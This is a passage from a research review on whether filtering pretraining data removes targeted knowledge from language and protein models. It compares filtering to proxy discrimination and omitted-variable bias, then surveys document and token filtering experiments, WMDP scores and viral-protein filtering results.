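Each model's gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who received the favourable prediction. In the masked model, the other features keep the weights they had when the model was trained with the trait, so the difference between its gap and the unrestricted model's gap roughly measures the trait's own effect. The last column of the table gives the share of that effect that returned when a model was trained without the trait.

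| Dataset and model | Gap with the trait | Gap without it | Gap with train-then-mask | Share of the trait's effect that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, linear | 17.0 points | 16.3 | 9.2 | 91% |
| Adult Income, neural network | 17.3 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 92% |
| German Credit, linear | 26 | 23 | 19 | 57% |
| German Credit, neural network | 23 | 17 | 16 | 14% |
| COMPAS, linear | 35 | 22 | 20 | 13% |
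| COMPAS, neural network | 35 | 25 | 22 | 23% |

Deleting the sex column from the Adult Income dataset had almost no effect, probably because the records include family relationships such as husband and wife, which largely reveal a person's sex. In the COMPAS dataset, deleting the race column removed most of the effect of race.

The percentages are approximate. The three models approve different numbers of people, which also affects the gap. The German Credit dataset is so small that the difference between 57% and 14% may be mostly noise. Still, the contrast between Adult Income and COMPAS is large and appears with both kinds of model.

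Hiding a second trait didn't help. When Ghili and colleagues removed both sex and race from the Adult Income dataset, the gap between men and women was 17.0 points, the same as for the linear model that used every feature. Masking both traits after training reduced the gap to 8.3 points.

Accuracy barely reflected any of this. On Adult Income the three linear models were right 82.5%, 82.4% and 82.3% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 75.6% of the time. The masked model has far less proxying but was almost as accurate, so sex can't have added much accuracy in the first place. Steady accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't show that proxies had replaced sex completely.

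### Criminal records and job applications

Human decision-makers can use proxies too. "Ban the box" laws remove the question about criminal convictions, often a tick box, from job application forms, though employers may still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. The risk was that employers who could no longer see records would use race to guess who had one.

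For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) tested the effect of ban-the-box laws by sending nearly 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's ban-the-box law took effect in 2015. The applicants were fictitious men of about 21 or 22 applying for entry-level jobs, mostly in shops and restaurants. Each employer received applications in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. Agan and Starr assigned felony convictions at random.

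Before the laws, employers who asked about criminal records called back 11.1% of white applicants and 10.9% of Black applicants. Among employers who did not ask, the rates were 12.5% and 9.4%. The wider gap suggested that employers without the information relied more on race, though the two sets of employers might have differed in other ways.

The table covers employers that dropped the question because of the law. Callbacks also rose by 1.3 points at employers the law did not affect, so the last column subtracts that amount.

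| Applicant | Callback rate before | After | Change, less the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 points |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 |

White men with records gained the most from the laws, and Black men without records lost. In their main analysis, Agan and Starr compared the change in the race gap at employers that dropped the criminal-record question with the change at employers that had never asked it. They estimated that the laws widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 45% more afterwards (43% in the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, 2018). The estimate is not very precise, and in several of their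 checks it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

An ideal predictor would have changed its behaviour much less. Agan and Starr found in a national survey that 29.4% of young Black men without a college degree had a conviction, compared with 24.7% of young white men. When employers could see records, the callback rate was 5.2 percentage points lower for applicants who had one. If employers who couldn't see records had weighted that penalty by the true 4.7-point difference in conviction rates, the race gap in callbacks would have grown by about a quarter of a point, but it grew by about 16 times that amount.

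Competition for interviews could explain part of this, because an employer who ranks applicants can turn a tiny difference in estimated risk into a large difference in callbacks. If so, employers should also have used education. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a GED, an alternative to a high school diploma, had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with the diploma, so the GED is a much better proxy than race. Agan and Starr also randomly varied this credential, and found no significant sign that employers gave it more weight once records were hidden. They conclude that employers acted on an exaggerated idea of racial differences in crime.

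Employers therefore relied much more on race, even though it gave them very little information about who had a record. Given the survey's conviction rates and equal numbers of Black and white men, race accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in who has a record. In the experiment it accounted for none, because Agan and Starr had assigned the records at random. A trained model should be more likely than an employer to rely on the GED rather than race, because training favors whichever input predicts best.

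#### Studies of actual employment

The experiment measured callbacks, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. Doleac and Hansen (2018) studied employment outcomes in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*. According to Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, their earlier working paper found that employment fell among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree in places with these laws. Shoag and Veuger used a different national survey and found that employment of Black men rose. In Starr's preliminary analysis, racial disparities in local government employment grew in one of the two surveys and did not change significantly in the other.

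The evidence is clearer that the laws did little for people with records, at least in the two places where researchers linked criminal histories to employment data. Agan reports that employment among people with records fell slightly in Massachusetts and did not change in Seattle.

These results are compatible with the callback experiment. Agan and Starr point out that half of their fictitious applicants of each race had a record, which is not true of real applicants. The laws could help Black men with records and hurt those without, and the net effect on Black employment would depend on the size of each group and each effect. The National Employment Law Project, which supports the laws, however, argues in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (2016) that the discrimination was there already, and calls for stronger enforcement of antidiscrimination laws.

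Agan and Starr cite other studies in which employers seemed to discriminate more by race when they lacked drug tests or credit checks. When a retail chain introduced a personality test on which Black applicants scored lower, its hiring of Black workers did not fall. The researchers attributed this to managers having already assumed a similar difference based on race.

### What made the proxies visible

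In each case, the researchers had information the decision-makers lacked. The insurers' models contained no race data, so the insurers could not have run the FTC's test on their own variables. Ghili and colleagues had the sensitive column and could train with or without it. Agan and Starr knew which applicants had records, and had also observed the same kinds of employers while the form still asked about them. From the later callback rates alone, 15% for white applicants and 11% for Black applicants, they could not have told whether employers had begun using race as a proxy for a record or had already been discriminating by race.

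Neither employment survey records convictions, so researchers cannot separate the effects on people with and without records. Agan and Starr also note that the surveys show only roughly which workers each law covered, and think these limitations might explain why the results conflict.

For this reason, several legal scholars want data on the hidden trait to be collected. Prince and Schwarcz suggest in the *Iowa Law Review* that regulators could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes legal caps on a variable's "proxy power." Under its proposal, plaintiffs would have to show that a less discriminatory algorithm exists, which they can do only if they have data to test it on.

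Researchers also haven't settled on what to measure. Tschantz distinguishes a proxy's capacity (how accurately it can reconstruct the trait) from its use (whether it affects the decision). Almost any useful feature has some capacity, so Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for parts of a model that correlate closely with the trait and also influence the model's output.

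A model's capacity to infer a trait can differ greatly from its use of that trait. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, the text revealed gender almost perfectly, but gender cues had only a small effect on the predicted score. They needed to know each applicant's gender to measure capacity, and they had to change the gender cues and rerun the model to measure use.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with insurers who hold only a deliberately scrambled version of the trait. The scrambled version must still be statistically related to the real one, or insurers could not use it to correct their prices.

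## Is deleting documents the same as leaving out a variable?

Deleting documents is mostly not the same as leaving out a variable. Leaving out a variable removes a column from the data but keeps every row, so the model must still predict the outcomes that the variable explained. Deleting documents removes whole rows, including their outcomes. This comparison is an original inference from the regression example, not a published result, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026) come close to the half about deleting documents. They note in *DETER* that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the removed subject. Its behaviour there is a by-product of training on everything else.

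For a language model, a row is a single training prediction, in which the inputs are the text so far and the outcome is the next word. A long document supplies thousands of rows. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the rows in the corpus. A lender's model trained without race must still fit past decisions that depended on race, and giving weight to postcode reduces its error. But a language model trained without virology papers never has to predict their sentences, so deleting the papers removes most of the pressure to learn a proxy for virology.

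### The worked example with rows deleted

In the worked example, *Y* = *X* + 2*Z*, and *X* averages 0 where *Z* = 0 and 2 where *Z* = 1. Dropping the column *Z* raised the slope on *X* from 1 to 1.5.

If the analyst instead deletes every row with *Z* = 1, *Y* equals *X* in the remaining rows, so the fitted line has a slope of 1. *Z* no longer varies, so it cannot correlate with *X*, and the omitted-variable bias is zero.

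Train-then-mask gives the same predictor as filtering when it sets *Z* to 0, before its last step adds a constant. But the masked model still contains the coefficient of 2 on *Z*, so anyone who can set *Z* back to 1 can recover the full model. The filtered model never learned that coefficient, so setting *Z* to 1 would not recover the full model.

For a person with *X* = 2 and *Z* = 1, the filtered model predicts 2 when the true outcome is 4. It makes the same error of 2 for everyone with *Z* = 1, whatever their *X*, because it has not learned the effect of *Z* and does not use *X* as a proxy for it. The model without the column does use *X* as a proxy, and its prediction of 3.5 is closer to the true outcome.

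### What brings the pressure back

#### Documents that the filter misses

Let *p* be the share of the remaining rows that have *Z* = 1, and suppose the analyst cannot see *Z*. Writing *q* for 4*p*(1 − *p*), the omitted-variable formula gives:

slope = 1 + *q* / (1 + *q*)

| What the analyst removes | Slope on *X* | Prediction at *X* = 2, *Z* = 1 (true value 4) | Average squared error where *Z* = 1 |
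|---|---|---|---|
| The column *Z*, keeping all rows | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All rows with *Z* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Most of them, leaving *p* = 1% | 1.04 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Most of them, leaving *p* = 10% | 1.26 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

A few missed rows hardly move the straight line, but they affect a more flexible model more. If *X* follows a bell curve within each group and *p* is 1%, about 80% of the remaining rows near *X* = 4 have *Z* = 1, because values that high are rare in the other group. The best curve therefore predicts 5.6 at *X* = 4, close to the true 6 for the second group, while the straight line predicts 4.2. By the same reasoning, the share of hazardous documents in the whole corpus may matter less than their share among documents that resemble the user's question. On a narrow technical subject, the few documents the filter missed could be nearly all the relevant text the model has seen.

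The table also assumes that *Z* is hidden in the missed rows, whereas a language model reads a missed document in full. If the analyst could see *Z*, a regression would recover its effect exactly from a few missed rows, since this example has no noise. A language model that did the same with missed documents would learn the removed knowledge directly, without any proxy. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on English documents that occasionally quoted a little French, and researchers could still get basic French from it.

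#### Retained text that depends on the removed knowledge

A news report on an outbreak may pass any reasonable filter, yet a model that knows how viruses spread can predict some of its sentences more easily. In such text, the outcome stays in the data while its explanation is missing, as with an omitted variable, so training favours a substitute for the explanation.

Experiments on simple facts suggest that language models can learn a lot from related text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and repeated a short stretch of their pretraining with some documents replaced. They targeted facts that the models had originally learned during that stretch, such as the capital of France. First they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above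 the score from always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* half, the models did not learn the facts at all.

The second intervention changed far more of the documents than the first (17% to 44%, compared with 0.5% to 5%). The accuracy that remained after the first intervention may also come partly from earlier training, when the models could have seen the same pairs of names, so we can't attribute all of it to substitution.

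Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided the problem of earlier exposure by training small models from scratch. They removed every sentence that contained both names in a fact, as well as sentences that contained only one if that name was not too common. The models kept most of their accuracy on facts that the original corpus supported well. Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% for one trained on a broader collection of text.

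Some of it may have survived for mundane reasons. The filter could miss a name written in an unusual way. The test was also multiple choice, so deleting "Warsaw" removed a tempting wrong answer from questions about other capitals, which let the filtered model get some of those right. Still, very common names such as France stayed in the corpus, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. When Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences most influenced the unfiltered Wikipedia model's answers, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

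Text in another language can supply removed facts, just as leftover text can. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took a model that had already learned facts from English and trained it further on Persian text. Without the Persian sentences that named both halves of a fact, the model could still give many of those facts in Persian. A stricter intervention removed every mention of the fact's subject. Removing a similar amount of text at random hardly changed accuracy, so the amount of missing text does not explain the stricter intervention's effect.

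Grammar allows a cleaner test because researchers can define a construction precisely and delete every sentence that contains it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained this way lost little accuracy on most of the deleted constructions, and attributes this to "indirect evidence" in the remaining sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it and used a statistical estimate of influence to pick the 60,000 most helpful of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. When they retrained the models without those 60,000, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed 60,000 similar sentences at random.

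The helpful sentences shared little extra vocabulary with the test questions, so a keyword filter would not have found them. They did share structure with the questions. At the median, they met the structural conditions that defined a phenomenon 4.7 times as often as the random sentences did.

This shows that retained text can carry knowledge of a deleted construction, but not that deletion made the models rely on that text more. Dai and colleagues measured influence in models trained on the *full* corpus, and those models already relied mainly on indirect evidence. A median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon. In a regression, this would be like a coefficient on *X* that was already large before anyone dropped *Z*.

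Indirect evidence isn't always enough, either. Sindlinger and colleagues also deleted four grammatical constructions, and in their larger training runs accuracy on three of them fell to chance or below. They had deliberately chosen constructions that depend on rare sentence types or on a few particular words, such as "anymore", which normally needs a negative. Ordinary text probably contains fewer closely related constructions for these than for most of the grammar that the other two studies examined.

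#### A filter that selects on the outcome

In the table, the filter missed rows with *Z* = 1 at random. Suppose it instead deletes every row where *Y* is above 2. With bell curves as before, it removes 98% of the rows with *Z* = 1 and 2% of the others. The *Z* = 1 rows that survive have a very low *X*, so *X* and *Z* are now slightly negatively correlated in the remaining data. The slope falls to 0.98, whereas it would have been 1.08 if the filter had missed the same number of rows at random.

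All text filters select on the outcome to some extent, because they judge a document by the same words that the model would learn to predict. A keyword list removes documents that use the technical terms and keeps those that explain the subject without them. The remaining hazardous documents are therefore unrepresentative, and a model could learn a version of the subject that is distorted in ways nobody chose. Rathi and Radford raise a related concern about their own classifier. They trained it to recognise medical knowledge, but some text may improve a model's medical abilities without containing such knowledge, and the classifier would miss it.

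#### How hazardous and ordinary knowledge combine

A model can also predict a deleted case correctly by extrapolating, even if nothing in training pushes it to. Suppose two ordinary skills, *A* and *B*, each raise an outcome by 1, and the hazardous capability needs both. The developer deletes every row where *A* and *B* occur together. If their effects simply add up, a linear model trained on the remaining rows learns each effect separately and correctly predicts 2 for the pair.

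Now suppose that having both skills adds another 3, so that the true outcome is 5. The model still predicts 2, because only the deleted rows contained the extra 3. Filtering should therefore work well when the hazardous documents contain something more than the sum of ordinary skills, such as hard-won practical know-how, and badly when the danger comes from combining well-known pieces. In a more complex version of the same problem, a language model may work out a missing fact from hints scattered across many documents.

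### Two ways to filter tokens

Token filtering keeps the rest of the document, including ordinary words whose explanation the filter has removed. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each unwanted token, and training ignores errors in predicting the placeholder.

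If a filter flags only the word "warfarin" in the sentence "He was taking warfarin, so the cut kept bleeding", loss masking removes the training signal for predicting that word. But the word is still in the model's input when it predicts "kept bleeding", and information about what warfarin does improves that prediction. The model therefore learns what the drug does without learning to name it.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use loss masking for this purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on facts about invented authors and masked the loss on the authors' names. When asked about an author by name, the model gave a fully correct answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% before fine-tuning and 28.2% for a model trained without masking. But the masked model wrote an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared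 with 34.3% for the model trained without masking.

If a developer wants the model not to understand the subject, this is a leak. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which uses a similar technique to protect private data, acknowledges that masked tokens stay visible as context and that the method therefore offers no formal privacy guarantee.

With removal, the model trains on "He was taking [placeholder], so the cut kept bleeding". It must still predict the outcome, "kept bleeding", without the input word that explains it, so removal is much closer to dropping a column. Training therefore favours using "taking" and "cut" to guess what sort of thing is missing.

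Loss masking is more like the first step of train-then-mask, because the word is still in the model's input during training, so the model doesn't need a proxy for it. But train-then-mask hides the variable after training, while users of a loss-masked model can still type "warfarin" into the prompt.

Removal differs somewhat from the statistical case. The analyst's model without *Z* is useful because it predicts *Y*, and nobody needs it to provide *Z*. A misuser would want the hidden content itself, and a model that has learned that some unnamed substance prolongs bleeding can't identify it. The filter also flags whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", so it removes many of the dependent words too. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removal suppressed medical knowledge more than loss masking did, so any pressure towards proxies that the placeholders created evidently did not outweigh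 the loss of the words themselves.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took the placeholder idea furthest in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184 throughout pretraining. On one test of facts, without any supporting passage, their largest model's accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 40.3% for its counterpart trained on the original text. The gap is partly due to the test itself, because they replaced the names in the questions too, and a model can't tell where PERSON184 was born without knowing who that is. Their software also missed 10% to 13% of the names in the corpus, and a description like "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name.

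More tellingly, the models without names did better than the ordinary ones when questions came with a supporting passage. On the same test of facts, a mid-sized model without names scored 42.4%, against 36.6% for the ordinary one. Since names gave these models no information, training had pushed them to rely more on the surrounding text. Cohen and colleagues wanted this harmless effect, but it looks like the shift of weight onto permitted inputs that the omitted-variable formula describes.

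### What experiments should find

If this reasoning is right, filtering out whole documents should mostly leave a model without knowledge of the content removed, but the model should learn proxies for that content where the remaining text depends on it.

| What the experimenter changes | If the model is ignorant | If the model substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous documents missed | Capability is near zero when the filter misses nothing, and rises quickly with the first misses | Capability is well above zero even when the filter misses nothing |
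| Closeness of the retain domain | Removing neighbouring subjects matters little more than removing random text | Removing neighbouring subjects takes away much of the remaining capability |
| Model size, with a thorough filter | The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens | The gap narrows |

In the worked example, raising the share of missed rows from zero to 10% increases the slope by 0.26, and raising it from 10% to 50% adds only another 0.24. This suggests that the first hazardous documents a filter misses do the most damage. Rathi and Radford saw this pattern when they deliberately corrupted their filter's labels. A stricter test would start with a corpus in which researchers have identified every hazardous document, remove them all, and then put back a chosen number.

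Testing the second row of the table requires filters of varying strictness. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used two on Wikipedia, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. If the neighbouring subjects supply substitutes, performance on biology should drop more under the strict filter than the amount of deleted text can explain, so the comparison needs a third model that loses the same amount of unrelated text. The influence measurements of Dai and colleagues would test this more directly, by showing whether the neighbouring text matters more to a filtered model than to an unfiltered one.

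The effect of model size is the hardest to predict because a larger model could widen or narrow the gap. A larger unfiltered model learns more from the hazardous documents, which widens it. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar for words like "anymore" when they increased both model size and training data. Deleting the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by 16 points in the smallest run and 32 in the largest. But a larger filtered model should also learn more from each missed document and each indirect clue, which would narrow the gap. Rathi and Radford suggest that the curve could be U-shaped, with filtering growing more effective up to some size and less effective beyond it. With a perfect filter and no clues in the retained text, the gap should never start to close. If it does close, the next step would be to remove the missed documents and train again. If the gap still closed,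 that would suggest substitution.

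## How much of the removed knowledge do filtered models still have?

Filtered models kept between none and about two-thirds of the targeted knowledge, depending on the filter, the subject and the test. Researchers measured this by pretraining matching models on filtered and unfiltered data, then testing them before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge. Some of the remaining knowledge came from documents that the filters missed, and some of the test scores reflected skill at multiple-choice questions. The best evidence that permitted data can supply a removed ability comes from protein models, where such data accounted for about a third of the improvement from greater model size.

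### Knowledge related to weapons

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in each pair trained on the same number of documents. On questions from WMDP, the filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%, each ±0.4 points.

They describe this as a 33% reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 points. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score 25% by guessing, and only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge:

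share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. If the two margins of error are independent, the share removed is plausibly between 28% and 39%. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on their harmless tests, which included ordinary chemistry and biology. But their unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on the hazardous-knowledge test, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

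O'Brien and colleagues started from a more knowledgeable model and removed more. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total.

The two filters differed only in the last stage, where the strong one removed 9.36% of documents and the weak one, which added a classifier, removed 4.96%. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those it should have. When that test included web pages, more than half of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

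The table gives the results on WMDP-Bio. The last column applies the same calculation as above.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Share kept (strong; weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 54%; 58% |
| The 405 easiest to guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50%; 66% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 53%; 49% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | none; 16% |

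Filtering had little effect on general abilities. The average over four tests, covering academic subjects, common sense and reading, fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strong filter and rose to 57.9% with the weak one. Most of that rise came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is probably noise. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology, which a developer would want to keep, but their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

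### Knowledge or good guessing?

The first three rows of the table suggest that filtered models kept about half of what the unfiltered model knew, while the last row suggests almost nothing. The difference depends on how much of a multiple-choice score comes from knowledge.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, higher than either filtered model. To find guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues tested three models with the questions hidden, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. Removing the 405 questions that all three got right left the 868 in the third row.

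Guessing still helps on the cleaned set. After subtracting the 405 questions from each model's total, the three models would score about 27% to 34% on the remaining 868 without seeing the questions. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% when shown the questions. The filtered models may be worse at guessing than the three models, two of which are much larger, but much of their apparent knowledge could still be test-taking skill.

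In the second cleaned set, the model cannot compare the options. Its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On this test, the model trained with the strong filter scored no better than chance.

That result doesn't prove that the filtered models know nothing, because this version of the test is also harder. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. A model that retains a fact weakly might pick the right answer when shown all four options, but not assign it the highest probability when given only the question. The filtered models' actual knowledge is probably between the levels shown in the third and fourth rows, and closer to the fourth.

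General familiarity with biology also seems to help with guessing, probably because a model that has read more biology can reject more of the implausible options. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the 405 easily guessed questions, but by less than 9 on the others. If the shortcuts depended only on features such as length, deleting biology papers should hardly have affected them.

A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added deliberately false biology documents to the last stage of training, hoping to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. False documents can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

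They also checked whether the filtered models did badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one filtered and one unfiltered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after screening out those on the hazardous subject. Both models improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

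### Removing medicine by document or by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to remove (the forget domain) because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. The knowledge to keep (the retain domain) included biology, which is close enough to medicine that careless filtering could remove some of it too. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

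The first experiments compared filters on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, filtering individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

Their main measure translates lost ability into lost computation:

1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size, and plot the computation each one used against its loss on medical text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the text.
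2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
3. Read off the plot how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

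The 7,000-fold slowdown seems to rely on extending the line on the plot well beyond the range of the unfiltered models. The computation for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest unfiltered model in the series used about 1/900 as much as the largest. The measure also favours token filtering, since training with it doesn't reward predicting medical words. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about loss masking.

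They therefore also tested their largest models with questions. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, without noticeably lowering scores in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. They didn't report exam results for the smaller models because even the unfiltered ones scored too low to show any effect of filtering.

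The filters differ more on free-response questions. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 grade answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers 10 to 20 times less correct and three to four times less relevant and coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect.

Some of these answers look like failed attempts at substitution. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models wrote about temperatures in degrees. They had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" from the remaining text and used it in place of the medical one. A model that had seen the medical words but never learned to predict them attributed botulism partly to bullying and social media. The document-filtered model attributed it to food poisoning from *Salmonella*, which is wrong but much closer. Each model used what it had left, as a lender's model uses postcode when it can't use race, but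 the substitutes were useless for answering the question.

#### Why document filtering leaves more behind

The difference between 30-fold and 7,000-fold could arise without any substitution. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents in the corpus, while the document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 59% of the documents therefore passed the document filter despite containing some medical material, often just a few words. The document filter also discarded a lot of harmless text, since about half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were not medical.

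Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such mistakes by randomly flipping some of the token classifier's labels between medical and harmless, then training models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but each further increase had less effect. Even before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, so the 7,000-fold result already includes the effect of some mistakes.

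Starting the filtering late had a similar effect. When it began after 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. The models learned a good deal of medicine from that short period of exposure.

These results suggest that missed material accounts for much of what a badly filtered model knows. If models could learn most of the medicine from harmless text, a few more labelling errors would hardly have mattered. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text. Large enough models can then relearn the retain domain from what is left, but Rathi and Radford found that heavier filtering also made models worse at everything else.

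### What non-viral data teaches about viruses

Protein data allows a cleaner test of substitution because researchers can use its labels to remove nearly all of the forget domain. Maiwald and colleagues (October 2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a database of nearly 50 million protein sequences. Their main filter removed all 434,907 viral proteins, or 0.9% of the total. Each model learned to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

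In one test, the model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score measures how well its ranking agrees with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered model's average score on viral proteins by 0.196. The filtered model gained 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

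The filtered models had almost no viral proteins to learn from, so the 36% is an estimate of how much of the improvement comes from the remaining data. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, because there were only 31 viral tests and their results varied widely. It also leaves out what the smallest models could already do, which filtering did not measurably change.

Some of this improvement probably came from close relatives of the deleted proteins. About 1.9 million non-viral sequences in the database match a viral sequence in at least 30% of their amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained a second set of models without these relatives. The table shows how much each filter increased prediction error at each model size, measured in nats, a standard unit for such error.

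| Parameters | Change in mutation score, viral proteins removed | Added error on viral proteins, viral proteins removed | Further error when relatives are removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | −0.019 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | 0.173 | 0.086 |

Removing the relatives made no significant difference to the two smallest models, but it increased the damage to the largest by half. The loss of training data in general can't explain the extra damage, because predictions for non-viral proteins barely changed. Larger models had evidently been learning something about viruses from non-viral proteins, which is the clearest sign of substitution in any of these experiments. Alternatively, some of the "non-viral" relatives may really be viral proteins that the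 main filter missed, since viruses can insert their genes into their hosts' genomes.

Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families. Its predictions for the remaining families hardly changed, so knowledge of one family contributed little to knowledge of another.

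The effect of filtering also depended on the kind of task. Some of the mutation tests measure whether a protein remains stable, and others measure how well it functions. At the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of stability. This makes sense if proteins stay folded for much the same reasons in viruses as elsewhere, while the features that make a virus successful are more specific to viruses.

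#### Large losses for some viruses, small ones for others

The average hides large differences between virus families. Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added prediction error in the largest model, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The mutation tests show a similar pattern:

| Virus family | Number of tests | Change in mutation score at 3 billion parameters |
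|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue and Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (infect bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral tests | 31 | −0.124 |

Only the retrovirus result is clearly different from zero. There were too few Flaviviridae tests to be confident that the score fell at all. Without the six retrovirus tests, the average loss would shrink from 0.124 to about 0.07.

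Influenza's smaller loss could mean that other proteins replaced the missing influenza data but not the missing retrovirus data. It could also mean that the unfiltered model had never learned much about influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. In their two largest models, families that the unfiltered model predicted well tended to lose more from filtering, and it predicted retroviruses best.

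The pattern is discouraging for safety because, at 650 million parameters, more than 80% of the added error fell on human viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Listed pathogens other than influenza A accounted for 5%, and influenza A for 0.3%. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the filter's effect on the viruses that matter most. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" and found that fine-tuning on the deleted families restores the lost performance.

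### The gap grows with model size

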